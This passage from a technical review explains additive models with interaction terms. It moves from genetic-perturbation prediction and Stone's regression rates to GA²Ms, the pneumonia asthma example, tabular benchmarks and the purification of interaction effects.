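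We cannot distinguish these explanations by R². Suppose a variant bound only if it had ten particular mutations. Then one variant in 1,024 (0.1 percent) would bind, and one-site terms without a link would explain 10/1,023 of the variance (1 percent). Both numbers match the data set. But a sum of ten equal effects inside a steep enough link reproduces this rule almost perfectly, so an additive score with a threshold and a tenth-order interaction can describe the same function. More sensitive measurements of the weak binders could separate the two biological explanations, since an additive score implies that some variants with currently undetectable binding bind much better than others.

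Simulations give mixed evidence on whether fitting a link is safe. Park and colleagues generated data with random three-site effects and a link, and their method correctly attributed all of the variance to the third order. Dupic and colleagues simulated 12 sites with four harmful pair interactions and no link, and an additive fit to these data showed a curve that one could easily mistake for a measurement limit. A link seems safe when interactions of both signs are spread across the sites, and riskier when a few strong interactions all have the same sign.

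Low-order interactions can also matter more than their share suggests. *Epistasis facilitates functional evolution in an ancient transcription factor* (2024) found that third-order effects play almost no role in how a protein recognises DNA, but that pair interactions create many more places where a single mutation switches the protein from one DNA target to another.

### Adding the effects of two genes

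Biologists also want to predict what happens when they change the activity of two genes at once. There are about 200 million pairs among 20,000 genes, far too many to test. The additive model takes the measured expression (the RNA level of every gene) after each single change and subtracts the control once, so that it does not count twice:

ŷ_AB = y_A + y_B − y_control

The values are logarithms, so the effects multiply on the original scale. This is the anchored form of the additive model, with the untreated cell as the starting point. It has no parameters to fit, and experiments on 100 single genes give predictions for all 4,950 of their pairs.

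*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared this sum with seven deep-learning models. Five were foundation models pretrained on large single-cell datasets. The test data came from leukaemia cells in which Norman and colleagues had raised the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The deep models trained on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The additive model used no data from pairs. The comparison was repeated with five random splits of the pairs.

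Every deep model had a substantially larger error than the sum. The main error measure was the distance between predicted and observed expression over the 1,000 most active genes. Other choices of genes gave the same overall result, as did Pearson delta, the correlation between predicted and observed changes from the control.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested for interactions directly. Among 124,000 combinations of a pair and a measured gene, they found 5,035 where expression differed from the sum by more than noise would explain. That is 4 percent, or about 41 of the 1,000 genes for an average pair. The additive model misses all of them by construction. The deep models could find them, but none did better than a baseline that always predicts the untreated cell. That baseline gets some interactions right because predicting no change implies that every strong combined effect is weaker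 than the sum, and this was the most common kind of interaction (2.3 percent of all values, against 0.6 percent for effects stronger than the sum). The deep models rarely predicted the stronger kind and were usually wrong when they did.

### Replies about metrics, and a model that beats the sum

Several groups replied that a model can score well on the usual metrics without predicting the specific effects of each intervention. Most genes barely respond to a given intervention, so a model can keep its average error low by predicting nearly the same profile every time. *Diversity by Design* (2025) describes this collapse and reduces it by giving more weight to the genes that respond. If almost all interventions change cells in some common way, a model can also get a good Pearson delta by learning only that shared response. In *Systema* (2025), Viñas Torné and colleagues found that simple averages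 over perturbed cells performed comparably to established models on ten data sets.

These criticisms explain why a constant prediction can score well, but they are less damaging to the additive model, whose predictions differ for every pair. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) tests whether each of 13 metrics separates a deliberately good prediction from an uninformative one, using 14 data sets. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the constant and linear baselines, but they beat the additive model only "in some cases". *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) offers a plausible reason for the additive model's strength, which is that the two effects nearly add for many pairs. It also points out that scores based on average expression ignore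 how individual cells vary.

A newer model does better than the sum on the same leukaemia data. *OCCAM* (Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues, 2026) uses a multilayer perceptron, the standard kind of neural network, with added information about each gene from gene networks, text and protein sequences. The network is trained only on single changes. For a pair, it predicts the cell's state after the first change, uses that prediction as input for the second, and averages over the two possible orders. This lets the second effect depend on the state the first one produced. The study used 20 pairs to choose the best version of the network and 111 to test it.

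| Measure, over 111 pairs | OCCAM | Sum of single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson delta (higher is better) | 0.853 | 0.833 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.01225 | 0.01465 |
| Overlap with the genes that truly changed (higher is better) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The error is 16 percent lower. Pearson delta rose by 0.026 for the 36 pairs that Bendidi and colleagues classed as weakly additive and by 0.013 for the 36 strongly additive ones, as expected if the network had learned something about interactions. But choosing pairs far from the sum also favors pairs where noise made the sum look inaccurate, so the gain over all 111 pairs is better evidence.

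Part of the improvement probably comes from reducing noise rather than from modeling interactions. The sum combines the noise of three averages, while a network trained on many genes can smooth some of it away. On the strongly additive pairs, OCCAM's error was slightly lower than the difference between two halves of the real measurements (0.01079 against 0.01104). The sum remained better at discrimination, which tests whether a prediction is closer to the response of the right pair than to those of other pairs.

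The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (2026) stresses that the right metric depends on what a laboratory wants to do. For predicting the average response to an untested pair, the sum is easy to compute and hard to improve on by much. It can't help a laboratory find two genes whose joint effect is far larger than the sum of their separate effects, because it predicts an interaction of exactly zero for every pair.

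## Stone's regression rates: how many samples additivity saves

The sum of two single-gene effects needed no data on pairs, but an analyst usually has to estimate the component functions from noisy data. Between 1982 and 1994, the statistician Charles Stone worked out how many samples additivity saves in regression, where the task is to estimate f from n noisy observations y = f(x) + noise. The error here is the squared difference between the estimate and f, averaged over the inputs.

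No rate holds for every f. This follows from an older theorem that Bauer and Kohler (2017) recall in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*. For any method and any sequence of small errors that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some target keeps the method's expected error above that sequence at every sample size, even without noise. A rate therefore requires an assumption about f, usually smoothness. A function has smoothness p = 2 if each of its first derivatives changes by at most a constant C times the distance between two points. A bounded second derivative guarantees this. Larger p puts the same condition on higher derivatives.

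Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, proved that for functions of d inputs with smoothness p, the best possible squared error falls like

n^(−2p/(2p+d))

"Best possible" refers to the worst case. Some method achieves this rate, up to a constant factor, for every f in the class, and no method has a better worst-case rate. The largest error anywhere in the region falls almost as fast, with n/log n in place of n.

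Stone (1985), in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models*, then assumed that f is a sum of one-variable functions with smoothness p. The rate becomes

n^(−2p/(2p+1))

whatever the number of inputs. Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products*, dealt with the orders in between: if the component functions have up to m inputs each, m takes the place of d in the exponent. The result also covers logistic and Poisson regression, so the usual link functions do not change the rate. Even an unknown link need not change it, since Horowitz and Mammen later reached the one-input rate with a smooth link that they estimated from the data.

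The data also have to cover the region. Stone, Hansen and colleagues (1997), in *Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Extended Linear Modeling*, require the inputs' probability density to stay between two positive constants throughout it. This allows correlated inputs but rules out data that lie on a curve or in a narrow band.

### Where the exponent comes from

Consider one component function with m inputs. Cut the range of each input into intervals of width a, which gives cells of volume a^m, and fit a low-degree polynomial in every cell. A polynomial misses a function of smoothness p by about a^p, so the squared bias is about a^(2p). Each cell contains about n·a^m samples, and averaging that many noisy values leaves a variance of about 1/(n·a^m). The squared error is therefore of order

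a^(2p) + 1/(n·a^m)

which is the formula that Stone and colleagues give for splines with knot spacing a. Narrow cells reduce the bias but leave fewer samples in each. The two terms are equal when a = n^(−1/(2p+m)), and the error is then of order n^(−2p/(2p+m)). (Wood's rule of n^(1/9) basis functions for a cubic spline is the case p = 4, m = 1.) In an additive model every row helps to estimate every curve, so the number of inputs does not appear in the exponent.

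With p = 2, ten inputs, a target error of 0.01 and all constants set to one, the bias requires a^4 = 0.01. So a is about 0.316, and each input has about 3.16 intervals. The variance requires 100 samples per cell.

| Component functions | Cells per component | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| One input each | 3.16 | 316 |
| Pairs | 10 | 1,000 |
| Triples | 31.6 | 3,162 |
| One function of all ten inputs | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |

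Each extra input in a component multiplies the number of samples by the square root of 10. Higher accuracy widens the gap between the additive model and the model without structure, because halving the target error multiplies the number of samples by 2.4 for the first and by 11 for the second. Smoother functions narrow the gap. With p = 4, the smallest and largest sample counts in the table drop to 178 and about 32,000.

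When the inputs take only a few values each, as in the protein data, the saving does not depend on smoothness. *Nonasymptotic bounds on the L2 error of neural network regression estimates* (Hamers and Kohler, 2006) gives the example of 20 inputs with two values each. An arbitrary function of these inputs has 2^20 values to estimate, about a million, while an additive function has only 40, two for each input. The paper's error bounds, for neural networks with one hidden layer, are proportional to these counts divided by n, apart from a logarithmic factor.

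### What the constants hide

The figure of 316 samples for ten curves is too low, because it allows the whole error of 0.01 for a single curve. If the inputs are independent and each component averages to zero, the squared errors of the components add up. Each of the ten curves may then contribute only 0.001, which takes about 5,600 samples. With 45 pair surfaces, the number rises from 1,000 to about 300,000. With 120 triples, it reaches 14 million, more than the 10 million needed with no structure at all. This comparison overstates the disadvantage of triples a little, since a sum of 120 functions is usually rougher than any one of them, so the single function of ten inputs would need a larger constant too. Additive models still need fewer samples as the target error goes to zero, but at a realistic accuracy, having many components can eliminate most of the saving.

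Kandasamy and Yu (2016), in *Additive Approximations in High Dimensional Nonparametric Regression via the SALSA*, proved a bound that includes the number of inputs. For a model with all terms in m of the d inputs, the squared error is at most of order

d^(2m) · n^(−2p/(2p+m))

apart from logarithms. For a fixed order this is polynomial in d, whereas d sits in the exponent of n when there is no structure. But the factor is large. With ten inputs and pair terms it is 10,000, and the bound falls to 0.01 only at a billion samples. The actual requirement is probably much lower, because the proof multiplies by the number of components twice, and for independent inputs once is enough.

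Often only a few inputs matter, and the analyst does not know which. Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2010), in *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming*, studied additive functions in which only s of the d inputs have any effect. With independent inputs and s much smaller than d, the best possible squared error is of order

s·log(d)/n + s·n^(−2p/(2p+1))

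The term with the logarithm comes from having to find the right inputs, and the rest comes from estimating s curves once those inputs are known. No method can reduce the total by more than a constant factor.

Suppose 5 of 1,000 inputs matter, p is 2 and there are 1,000 samples. With constants set to one, finding the inputs contributes 0.035 to the error and estimating their curves contributes 0.020. Fitting all 1,000 curves would give an error of about 4, so not knowing which inputs matter adds comparatively little error if the method uses the fact that only a few do. The error from the search is small because it grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate inputs. There are 8 trillion ways to choose 5 inputs from 1,000, but it takes only 43 bits to identify one of them. Going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles the search error. In this example, the search contributes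 more error than estimating the curves up to about 16,000 samples.

Raskutti and colleagues analyse least squares with two penalties per curve, one on its roughness and one on its overall size. The size penalty is proportional to the curve's size, not its square, so it can shrink a useless curve to exactly zero.

Even with sparsity, for p = 2, the error stops shrinking if the number of relevant inputs grows as fast as n^(4/5), which is about 250 for 1,000 samples. The number can grow faster, with the error still shrinking, if the size of the whole sum has a fixed limit. When the inputs can vary independently, all the curves can peak at the same point, so a sum of many curves stays within the limit only if most of them are nearly flat.

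### When the truth has interactions

If f is not additive, the additive fit still converges at the one-input rate, but to the wrong function. Stone's 1985 theorem describes the limit: it is the additive function f* with the smallest mean squared distance from f. Since f − f* is uncorrelated with every additive function, the approximation and estimation errors add exactly once they are squared:

‖f − f̂‖² = ‖f − f*‖² + ‖f* − f̂‖²

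The first term is a floor, such as the 1/144 for xy with uniform inputs on the unit square.

A more flexible model therefore overtakes the additive one eventually, and the question is when. Suppose a function of ten inputs has pair interactions with a variance of 0.01 and higher-order interactions with another 0.01. The floor is then 0.02 for the additive model, 0.01 for the pair model and zero without structure. With p = 2, all constants set to one and no allowance for the number of components, the total squared errors are:

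| Samples | Additive | With pairs | No structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.268 |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.139 |
| 10,000 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.072 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.019 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The pair model overtakes the additive one at about 410 samples. The model without structure overtakes the additive one at about 880,000 samples and the pair model at about 9.9 million. So for most data sets a statistician is likely to see, the best of the three models is one whose assumed structure is certainly wrong. Accounting for the number of components would raise the sample size at which the pair model overtakes the additive one, because the pair model has 45 surfaces to estimate.

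Kandasamy and Yu observed the same pattern in a simulation, where they fitted models of order 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15 to a non-additive function of 15 inputs. Low orders had the smallest error when there were few samples, and high orders did when there were many. Their theory for non-additive targets bounds the error by a multiple of the approximation error plus a multiple of the estimation error. They could not turn this bound into a rate, because smoothness alone does not determine how quickly the approximation error falls as the order increases. They left open which additional assumptions would determine this.

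One can choose the order by cross-validation, which means fitting a model of each order to part of the data and comparing the errors on the rest. On real data, Kandasamy and Yu found that the best order was mostly above 1 but well below the number of inputs. It did not depend on sample size alone, since cross-validation chose order 1 for a data set with 18 inputs and 1,700 rows, but order 9 for housing data with 12 inputs and only 256 rows. Limiting the order can reduce the error substantially. On galaxy data with 20 inputs, a model of order 4 had a squared error of 0.00014, against 0.013 for standard kernel regression, which has no limit on the order.

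### Why smoothness alone is not enough

Without additivity, even very smooth functions can require a number of samples that grows quickly with the number of inputs d. The exponent in Stone's 1982 formula approaches −1 as p grows with d fixed, but the constants also depend on d. *Approximation of infinitely differentiable multivariate functions is intractable* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2009) considers functions on the unit cube whose values and derivatives of every order stay between −1 and 1. The measurements are free of noise, and each can be a function value, an integral or any other continuous linear quantity, chosen using earlier results. Even so, with fewer than 2^⌊d/2⌋ measurements, the best achievable worst-case error is exactly 1, which is also the error of a method that always answers 0.

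For 20 inputs, this means 1,023 measurements are worthless in the worst case. For 100 inputs, the threshold is 2^50, or about 10^15. Beyond that point the error eventually falls faster than any power of n, as the smoothness suggests, but nobody can take that many measurements.

To prove this, group the inputs into pairs and let z_1 = x_1 + x_2, z_2 = x_3 + x_4 and so on, so that each z runs from 0 to 2. Take all weighted sums of products of different z's. With s = ⌊d/2⌋ pairs there are 2^s such products, counting the constant. If there are fewer measurements than products, some choice of weights, not all zero, gives a function g for which every measurement is zero. Rescale g so that its largest absolute value is 1.

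This g belongs to the class. It is linear in each z, and a line that stays between −1 and 1 over an interval of length 2 has a slope of at most 1 in absolute value. Applying this to one z after another shows that all mixed derivatives also stay within the limits. Since g and −g give the same measurements, a method must give the same answer for both. At the point where they equal 1 and −1, that answer is off by at least 1 for one of them.

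The argument depends on high-order interactions, since most of these products involve many z's. If we allow only products of at most two z's, so that the functions have order 2, then 100 inputs leave 1 + 50 + 1,225 = 1,276 products instead of 2^50. The number of products now grows quadratically in d rather than exponentially. This smaller count does not prove that a good method exists, but Wasilkowski and Wozniakowski (2005), in *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multivariate Linear Problems with Finite-Order Weights; Worst Case Setting*, constructed algorithms for functions of limited order whose running time is polynomial in the number of inputs.

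A milder assumption allows high-order terms but requires them to be small. *Tractability of Approximating Multivariate Linear Functionals* (Novak and Woźniakowski, 2010) reviews results in which each input j has a weight γ_j. The mean square of the mixed derivative in a group of inputs, with the other inputs set to zero, cannot exceed the product of the group's weights. If γ_j = 1/j², the limit is 1/4 for inputs 1 and 2, 1/8,100 for inputs 9 and 10, and 1/14,400 for the first five inputs together.

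Suppose we want to compute the average of f over the unit cube from exact function values, with an error that is a given fraction of the error without any data. If all weights equal 1, the number of values needed grows exponentially with d. With weights γ_j = j^(−β), the number has a bound independent of d when β > 1 and a bound polynomial in d when β = 1. When 0 < β < 1, it grows faster than polynomially but slower than exponentially.

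Weights do not help with every task. The signed corner sum f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0), which measured how far xy is from additive, extends to d inputs with 2^d corners, where it depends only on the interaction of all d inputs. Small weights shrink this interaction, but they shrink the error of estimating the sum as 0 by the same factor, so the relative difficulty stays exponential. An additive model of lower order avoids the problem by setting the sum to zero in advance.

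### Fitting the curves

The standard way to fit an additive model is penalised least squares. It chooses the constant c and the curves f_j to minimise

Σ_i [y_i − c − Σ_j f_j(x_ij)]² + λ Σ_j ∫ f_j″(t)² dt

where i runs over the rows of the data and λ sets the price of wiggliness. The solution consists of cubic splines. Sadhanala and Tibshirani (2017), in *Additive Models with Trend Filtering*, describe the usual algorithm, backfitting, which updates one curve at a time. It subtracts the mean and all the other curves from y, smooths what is left against x_j, and makes the result the new f_j. Then it moves on to the next input and keeps cycling until the curves stop changing.

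In the earlier example x + y, suppose both inputs are normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.5. Smoothing x + y against x gives (1 + ρ)x = 1.5x. Subtracting this and smoothing the rest against y gives 0.75y. The next cycle gives 1.125x and 0.938y, and the one after that gives 1.031x and 0.984y. Each cycle multiplies the error by the square of the correlation, which is 1/4 here. Independent inputs therefore need only one cycle, but with a correlation of 0.99 each cycle removes only 2 percent of the error.

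Smoothing splines have trouble with curves that are smooth in one place and jagged in another, because the same λ applies everywhere. For curves that may jump but have a limited total rise and fall, the best possible rate is n^(−2/3). Smoothing splines, and all other methods whose fitted values are fixed weighted sums of the y_i, can do no better than n^(−1/2). With constants set to one, an error of 0.01 then requires 10,000 samples instead of 1,000. Sadhanala and Tibshirani reach the better rate by penalising the absolute values of changes in the curve instead of their squares, so a few abrupt changes add less to the penalty. In a simulation with three inputs and 3,000 rows, their best fit used about 42 effective degrees of freedom, compared with about 85 for the best smoothing-spline fit.

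At higher orders, merely listing the terms becomes a burden. Kandasamy and Yu avoid it with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two data points are. The prediction at a new point is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training points, so there is one coefficient per row however many terms the model has. Their kernel multiplies the similarities k_i in m different inputs and adds up the products over all sets of m inputs. For pairs, the sum equals

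½ [(Σ k_i)² − Σ k_i²]

which needs no list of pairs, and similar identities exist for every order. Harris (2019), in *Additive function approximation in the brain*, showed that a layer of neurons with random weights and m inputs each approximates an additive kernel of order m. Several brain areas have sparse wiring of roughly this kind, and Harris suggests that this may help animals learn from few examples.

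For medical data on bleeding, with 100 inputs and 200 training rows, cross-validation chose order 5. The fitted model has 200 coefficients and implicitly contains 75 million component functions, too many to plot.

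## Pairwise models on tabular data: accuracy and readability

Nobody can read a model with 75 million component functions, but a function of two inputs can be drawn as a heat map, with one input on each axis and colour showing the function's value. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, therefore stopped at order 2 and kept only the pairs that matter. They added a link function and called the result a GA²M, short for generalised additive model plus interactions. GA²Ms are mostly used on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column a different variable. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, explain that additive models remain competitive on such data because swapping two columns of a table loses no information, whereas the pixels of an image have a spatial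 arrangement that a model must use.

### Choosing pairs and fitting the components

A model with 20 inputs can include all 190 pairs, but with 5,000 inputs there are 12.5 million. Lou and colleagues rank the pairs with a screening method called FAST, which avoids fitting a full surface to each one. FAST starts from the residuals of the best sum of one-variable functions. For each pair, it splits each input's range at one point, which gives four quadrants, and predicts the residual in each quadrant by its mean. It tries all positions of the two splits and keeps the best. The more this model reduces the squared error, the higher the pair ranks.

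For xy with uniform inputs on the unit square, the residual is (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2). The best cuts, at x = 1/2 and y = 1/2, give quadrant means of 1/16 and −1/16. These explain 9/16 of the residual's variance, so FAST would easily detect the pair. It can miss interactions that change sign often. For sin(2πx)·sin(2πy), the best quadrants explain 66 percent of the variance, but doubling both frequencies lowers this to 8 percent.

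FAST is quick because it sorts each input into a few bins (eight in the experiments) and stores running totals, from which it computes any quadrant's mean in a fixed number of steps. In a test with ten inputs and 10,000 rows, it ranked all pairs in under a second, not counting about ten seconds to fit the one-variable terms. It ranked ten of the eleven true interactions above all other pairs. The most accurate competing method, which trains models with and without each interaction, found all eleven but took almost a week. FAST needs plenty of data when there are many candidate pairs. With 100 inputs, which form 4,950 pairs, its ranking became fairly reliable only at about a million rows.

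The final model keeps the one-variable functions fixed and fits functions of the selected pairs to the residuals. The best-known software for this is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which builds every component from small decision trees. A tree for a single input splits that input's range at one or more points and predicts a constant in each part. The algorithm fits such a tree to the current residuals using only the first input, adds a fraction of it to that input's curve, then does the same for the second input, and keeps cycling through the inputs. The finished curves are step functions. EBMs also average over models fitted to random resamples of the data, and the spread between these models gives error bars for the curves.

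Neural additive models fit each input's curve with a small neural network instead of trees. This changes the shape of the curves and how they are fitted, but not what their sum can represent, so these models still cannot represent xy without pair terms.

On ten data sets, Lou and colleagues found that adding pair terms to the one-variable model lowered its error by an average of 16 percent in regression and 19 percent in classification. Random forests, which average many deep trees and are not limited to pairwise interactions, had errors 17 and 21 percent lower than the one-variable model. The gain from pair terms varied widely. They cut the error rate from 17.8 to 8.6 percent in letter recognition, where random forests reached 6.2 percent, but only from 28.8 to 28.2 percent on a physics data set.

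Choosing pairs well matters most when the model can include only a small fraction of them. On a telecommunications data set with 48 inputs, 1,000 random pairs out of 1,128 did nearly as well as the 1,000 that FAST chose. On a data set with 5,000 inputs, the error rate was 3.95 percent without pairs, 3.53 percent with 1,000 random pairs and 2.91 percent with the pairs FAST chose.

### The pneumonia study

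In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a less accurate method produced readable rules, and one of them was that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A hospital that relied on the rule would send these patients home without the intensive care they needed.

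The researchers assumed that the neural networks contained the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it but could not tell what other similar patterns the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression for use with patients.

In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) fitted a GA²M to one of the project's data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. Cross-validation selected 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, giving 56 terms in all. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. This probability was 0.857 for the GA²M, 0.854 for the additive model without pairs, 0.846 for random forests and 0.843 for logistic regression.

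The plot for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the plots for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, early and aggressive treatment, but had not confirmed it. A doctor can correct such a term by setting it to zero or redrawing its plot, without retraining the model.

Other plots showed problems with the data. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because no patient had a recorded value in that range. Apparently someone had entered all normal rates as 0, the value for 91 percent of patients.

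The case for readable models here depends on someone with medical knowledge noticing that a plot looks odd, not on the small differences in accuracy. A harmful pattern that looks plausible would still go unnoticed. Setting the asthma term to zero may also fix only part of the problem. Wheezing is another of the 46 inputs, and since many asthmatics wheeze, its curve could include some of the same effect.

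### Accuracy on 300 data sets

Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a spline model with pair terms on TALENT, a collection of 300 tabular data sets with published results for about 30 other methods. For each input, the model uses the input itself and six splines, one straight-line and one cubic at each of 4, 16 and 64 knots. A pair term multiplies each of these seven functions of one input by the matching function of the other, and adds up the products with learned weights. Each pair adds only seven weights, compared with 100 coefficients for a full surface with ten B-splines per input, so the model can include every pair. However, a pair term can only represent surfaces that are sums of a few such products.

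| Task | Data sets | Rank of the spline model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 100 | 11 of 29 |
| Classification, two classes | 120 | 7 of 32 |
| Classification, more classes | 80 | 7 of 32 |

The model could probably be improved, since Dimitriadis and colleagues used one fixed setting for all data sets, while the other methods had been tuned extensively. They also coded categories as evenly spaced numbers, which imposes an order on categories that have none. The ranks do not show how large the differences are. The spline model was only slightly better on average than a standard multilayer perceptron, and much the same was true of the leading methods, so the differences near the top are probably small on most data sets.

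Dimitriadis and colleagues found that models with only one-variable terms did worse than pairwise models on every data set they tried. In early experiments, third-order terms were extremely computationally demanding and brought no significant improvement. The paper gives no figures for either finding, so it is hard to say how generally third-order terms fail to help. Such a failure would be unsurprising at ordinary sample sizes, where the estimation error of many extra components can outweigh what they add.

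### Predictions inside a gap in the data

Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested their model on inputs unlike its training data. For 40 regression data sets, they cut a connected region out of the middle of the data, trained on the rows outside it and tested on the rows inside. A search algorithm positioned the region to make the task hard for a simple model. They compared their model only with LightGBM, a leading method that boosts decision trees and lets each tree combine many inputs.

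They compared how much R² each model lost relative to an ordinary test, and based their conclusion on 22 of the 40 data sets. The spline model lost less on 18 of the 22. Its average loss was smaller by 0.247, with a p-value of 0.006 from bootstrapping the data sets and a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.49.

Two data sets account for 62 percent of the summed difference, and the average difference over the other 20 is about 0.10. The spline model succeeded on one of the two, treasury, where it kept an R² of 0.90 while LightGBM fell to −0.28, which is worse than always predicting the mean. On the other, which covers laptop prices, R² was −0.01 for the spline model and −2.36 for LightGBM, so neither was useful.

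The choice of the 22 data sets is a bigger problem because it depended on the results. Dimitriadis and colleagues left out data sets on which both models failed in the gap, both did very well there, or both were poor to begin with. Each rule is reasonable by itself, since comparing two failures teaches us little. But the first rule removed two data sets on computer activity where the spline model had R² values of −111 and −232, compared with about −5.5 for LightGBM. Adding just these two would change the mean difference in R² from 0.25 in favour of the spline model to about 14 against it.

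Counting wins is less sensitive to such extremes. In the paper's figures, the spline model has the smaller loss on 24 of the 40 data sets. If the two models were equally robust, it would win on at least that many about 13 percent of the time. The test gives some reason to think that additive structure helps inside a gap when the model works at all. It also shows that the spline model can fail much more badly than boosted trees, whose predictions rarely go far beyond the range of target values in the training data.

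### Choosing interactions with a foundation model

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN are now harder competitors than boosted trees. TabPFN is a large neural network trained on synthetic tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts new rows without further training. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to choose the interactions for an EBM. Its method, TabDistill, gives TabPFN the data, then hides different combinations of inputs, row by row, and measures how the prediction changes. A second algorithm explains these changes with a few interactions. The interactions that appear in the most rows become terms of the EBM.

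Jia and colleagues compared nine methods for selecting interactions on 79 data sets with fewer than 2,000 rows and fewer than ten inputs. In regression with one interaction allowed, TabDistill had an average rank of 1.8 and FAST had 3.6. With eight interactions, the ranks were closer, at 4.2 and 4.9, because one bad choice matters less when the model includes more interactions.

The comparison favours TabDistill in that it can choose terms in three inputs, while FAST can only choose pairs. For the prices of used Fiat 500 cars, TabDistill found an interaction between longitude, latitude and model type. This interaction may be correct and useful, but showing it takes a separate map for each model type. Average ranks also don't measure how much accuracy the better choice gains. Seven of the nine methods were variants of TabDistill.

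On the regression data sets from one of the three collections, Jia and colleagues also ranked six kinds of model by mean absolute error.

| Model | Average rank |
|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.63 |
| EBM with four interactions from TabDistill | 2.26 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 3.30 |
| Linear regression | 4.33 |
| Spline model with the same four interactions | 4.65 |
| Single decision tree | 4.78 |

On small tables, an additive model with a few interactions can beat boosted trees, but the best foundation models beat both. Foundation models are also no longer limited to small tables, since TabPFN 2.5 accepts up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 inputs. The accuracy of an additive model depends heavily on how it is fitted. The spline model from a standard software package had the same interactions as the EBM but ranked below linear regression, whereas the spline model of Dimitriadis and colleagues competed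 with the leading methods on TALENT.

### The same predictions from different plots

A pair term can absorb any function of either of its inputs, so the same model has many sets of plots. For any numbers α and β,

xy = −αβ + βx + αy + (x − α)(y − β)

Here βx and αy are the one-variable curves and the last product is the pair term. Both curves are zero when α = β = 0, rise with slope 1 when α = β = 1, and fall with slope −1 when α = β = −1. The predictions are identical in all three cases, but a reader who looks at the curve for x could conclude that x has no effect, raises the outcome, or lowers it, depending on the case.

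*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) removes this freedom by moving as much as possible out of the pair terms. For each value of one input, its purification algorithm averages the pair term over the other input and moves that mean from the pair term to the first input's curve. It does the same for the other input, and repeats until all these means are zero. It then moves the mean of each curve into the constant. The predictions never change, and the result is the functional ANOVA.

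In the misleading version with α = β = −1, the constant is −1, the curves are −x and −y, and the pair term is (x + 1)(y + 1). We assume the inputs are uniform on the unit square.

1. At a fixed x, the pair term averages 1.5(x + 1). Moving this to the curve for x gives 0.5x + 1.5 and leaves the pair term (x + 1)(y − 1/2).
2. At a fixed y, what remains averages 1.5(y − 1/2). Moving this to the curve for y gives 0.5y − 0.75 and leaves (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2).
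3. The curves have means of 1.75 and −0.5. Moving these to the constant gives −1 + 1.75 − 0.5 = 1/4.

The purified model is 1/4 + (x − 1/2)/2 + (y − 1/2)/2 + (x − 1/2)(y − 1/2), whatever α and β were at the start. Both curves now rise with slope 1/2. The algorithm needs only one pass for independent inputs and more for dependent inputs, where Lengerich and colleagues prove that it still converges quickly.

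Purification can change plots a lot. In a boosted-tree model of California house prices, the raw pair term for latitude and longitude had its highest values in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, the ocean peak disappeared and the influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas became visible. EBMs need less correction because they fit the one-variable curves first, but purification still clearly changed one curve in an EBM of deaths in intensive care. That curve was for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, which appeared in many interactions. Some purified curves were also more jagged, which means that noise had been hidden in the pair terms.

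The purified plots are unique only for a given distribution of the inputs. For xy with independent inputs, the slope of the curve for x equals the mean of y. If y averages 0.5 in one hospital and 0.9 in another, the same model produces curves with those two slopes. Each slope is the correct average effect of x for that hospital's patients. A plot therefore needs a label naming the population used to purify it, and anyone who applies the model elsewhere should purify it again with local data.

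### Correlated inputs

Purification cannot determine how to divide an effect between two correlated inputs. As with data on the diagonal of the square, equally accurate models can assign the effect to different inputs, and this can happen even when the correlation is imperfect. If x and z both have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, replacing a term x by z changes the predictions by z − x, which has a variance of only 0.02. Noise in the data can easily hide a change that small.

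Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found such disagreements when predicting which of 6,172 defendants in Florida would reoffend. They compared a standard EBM with a variant that always updates the input that reduces the error most. The standard version updates every input in turn, which spreads an effect over correlated inputs, while the variant concentrates it on the strongest. The variant's loss was only 0.5 percent higher, but it showed almost no effect of race or gender, while the standard EBM showed clear effects of both. A spline model of similar accuracy showed a strong effect of race.

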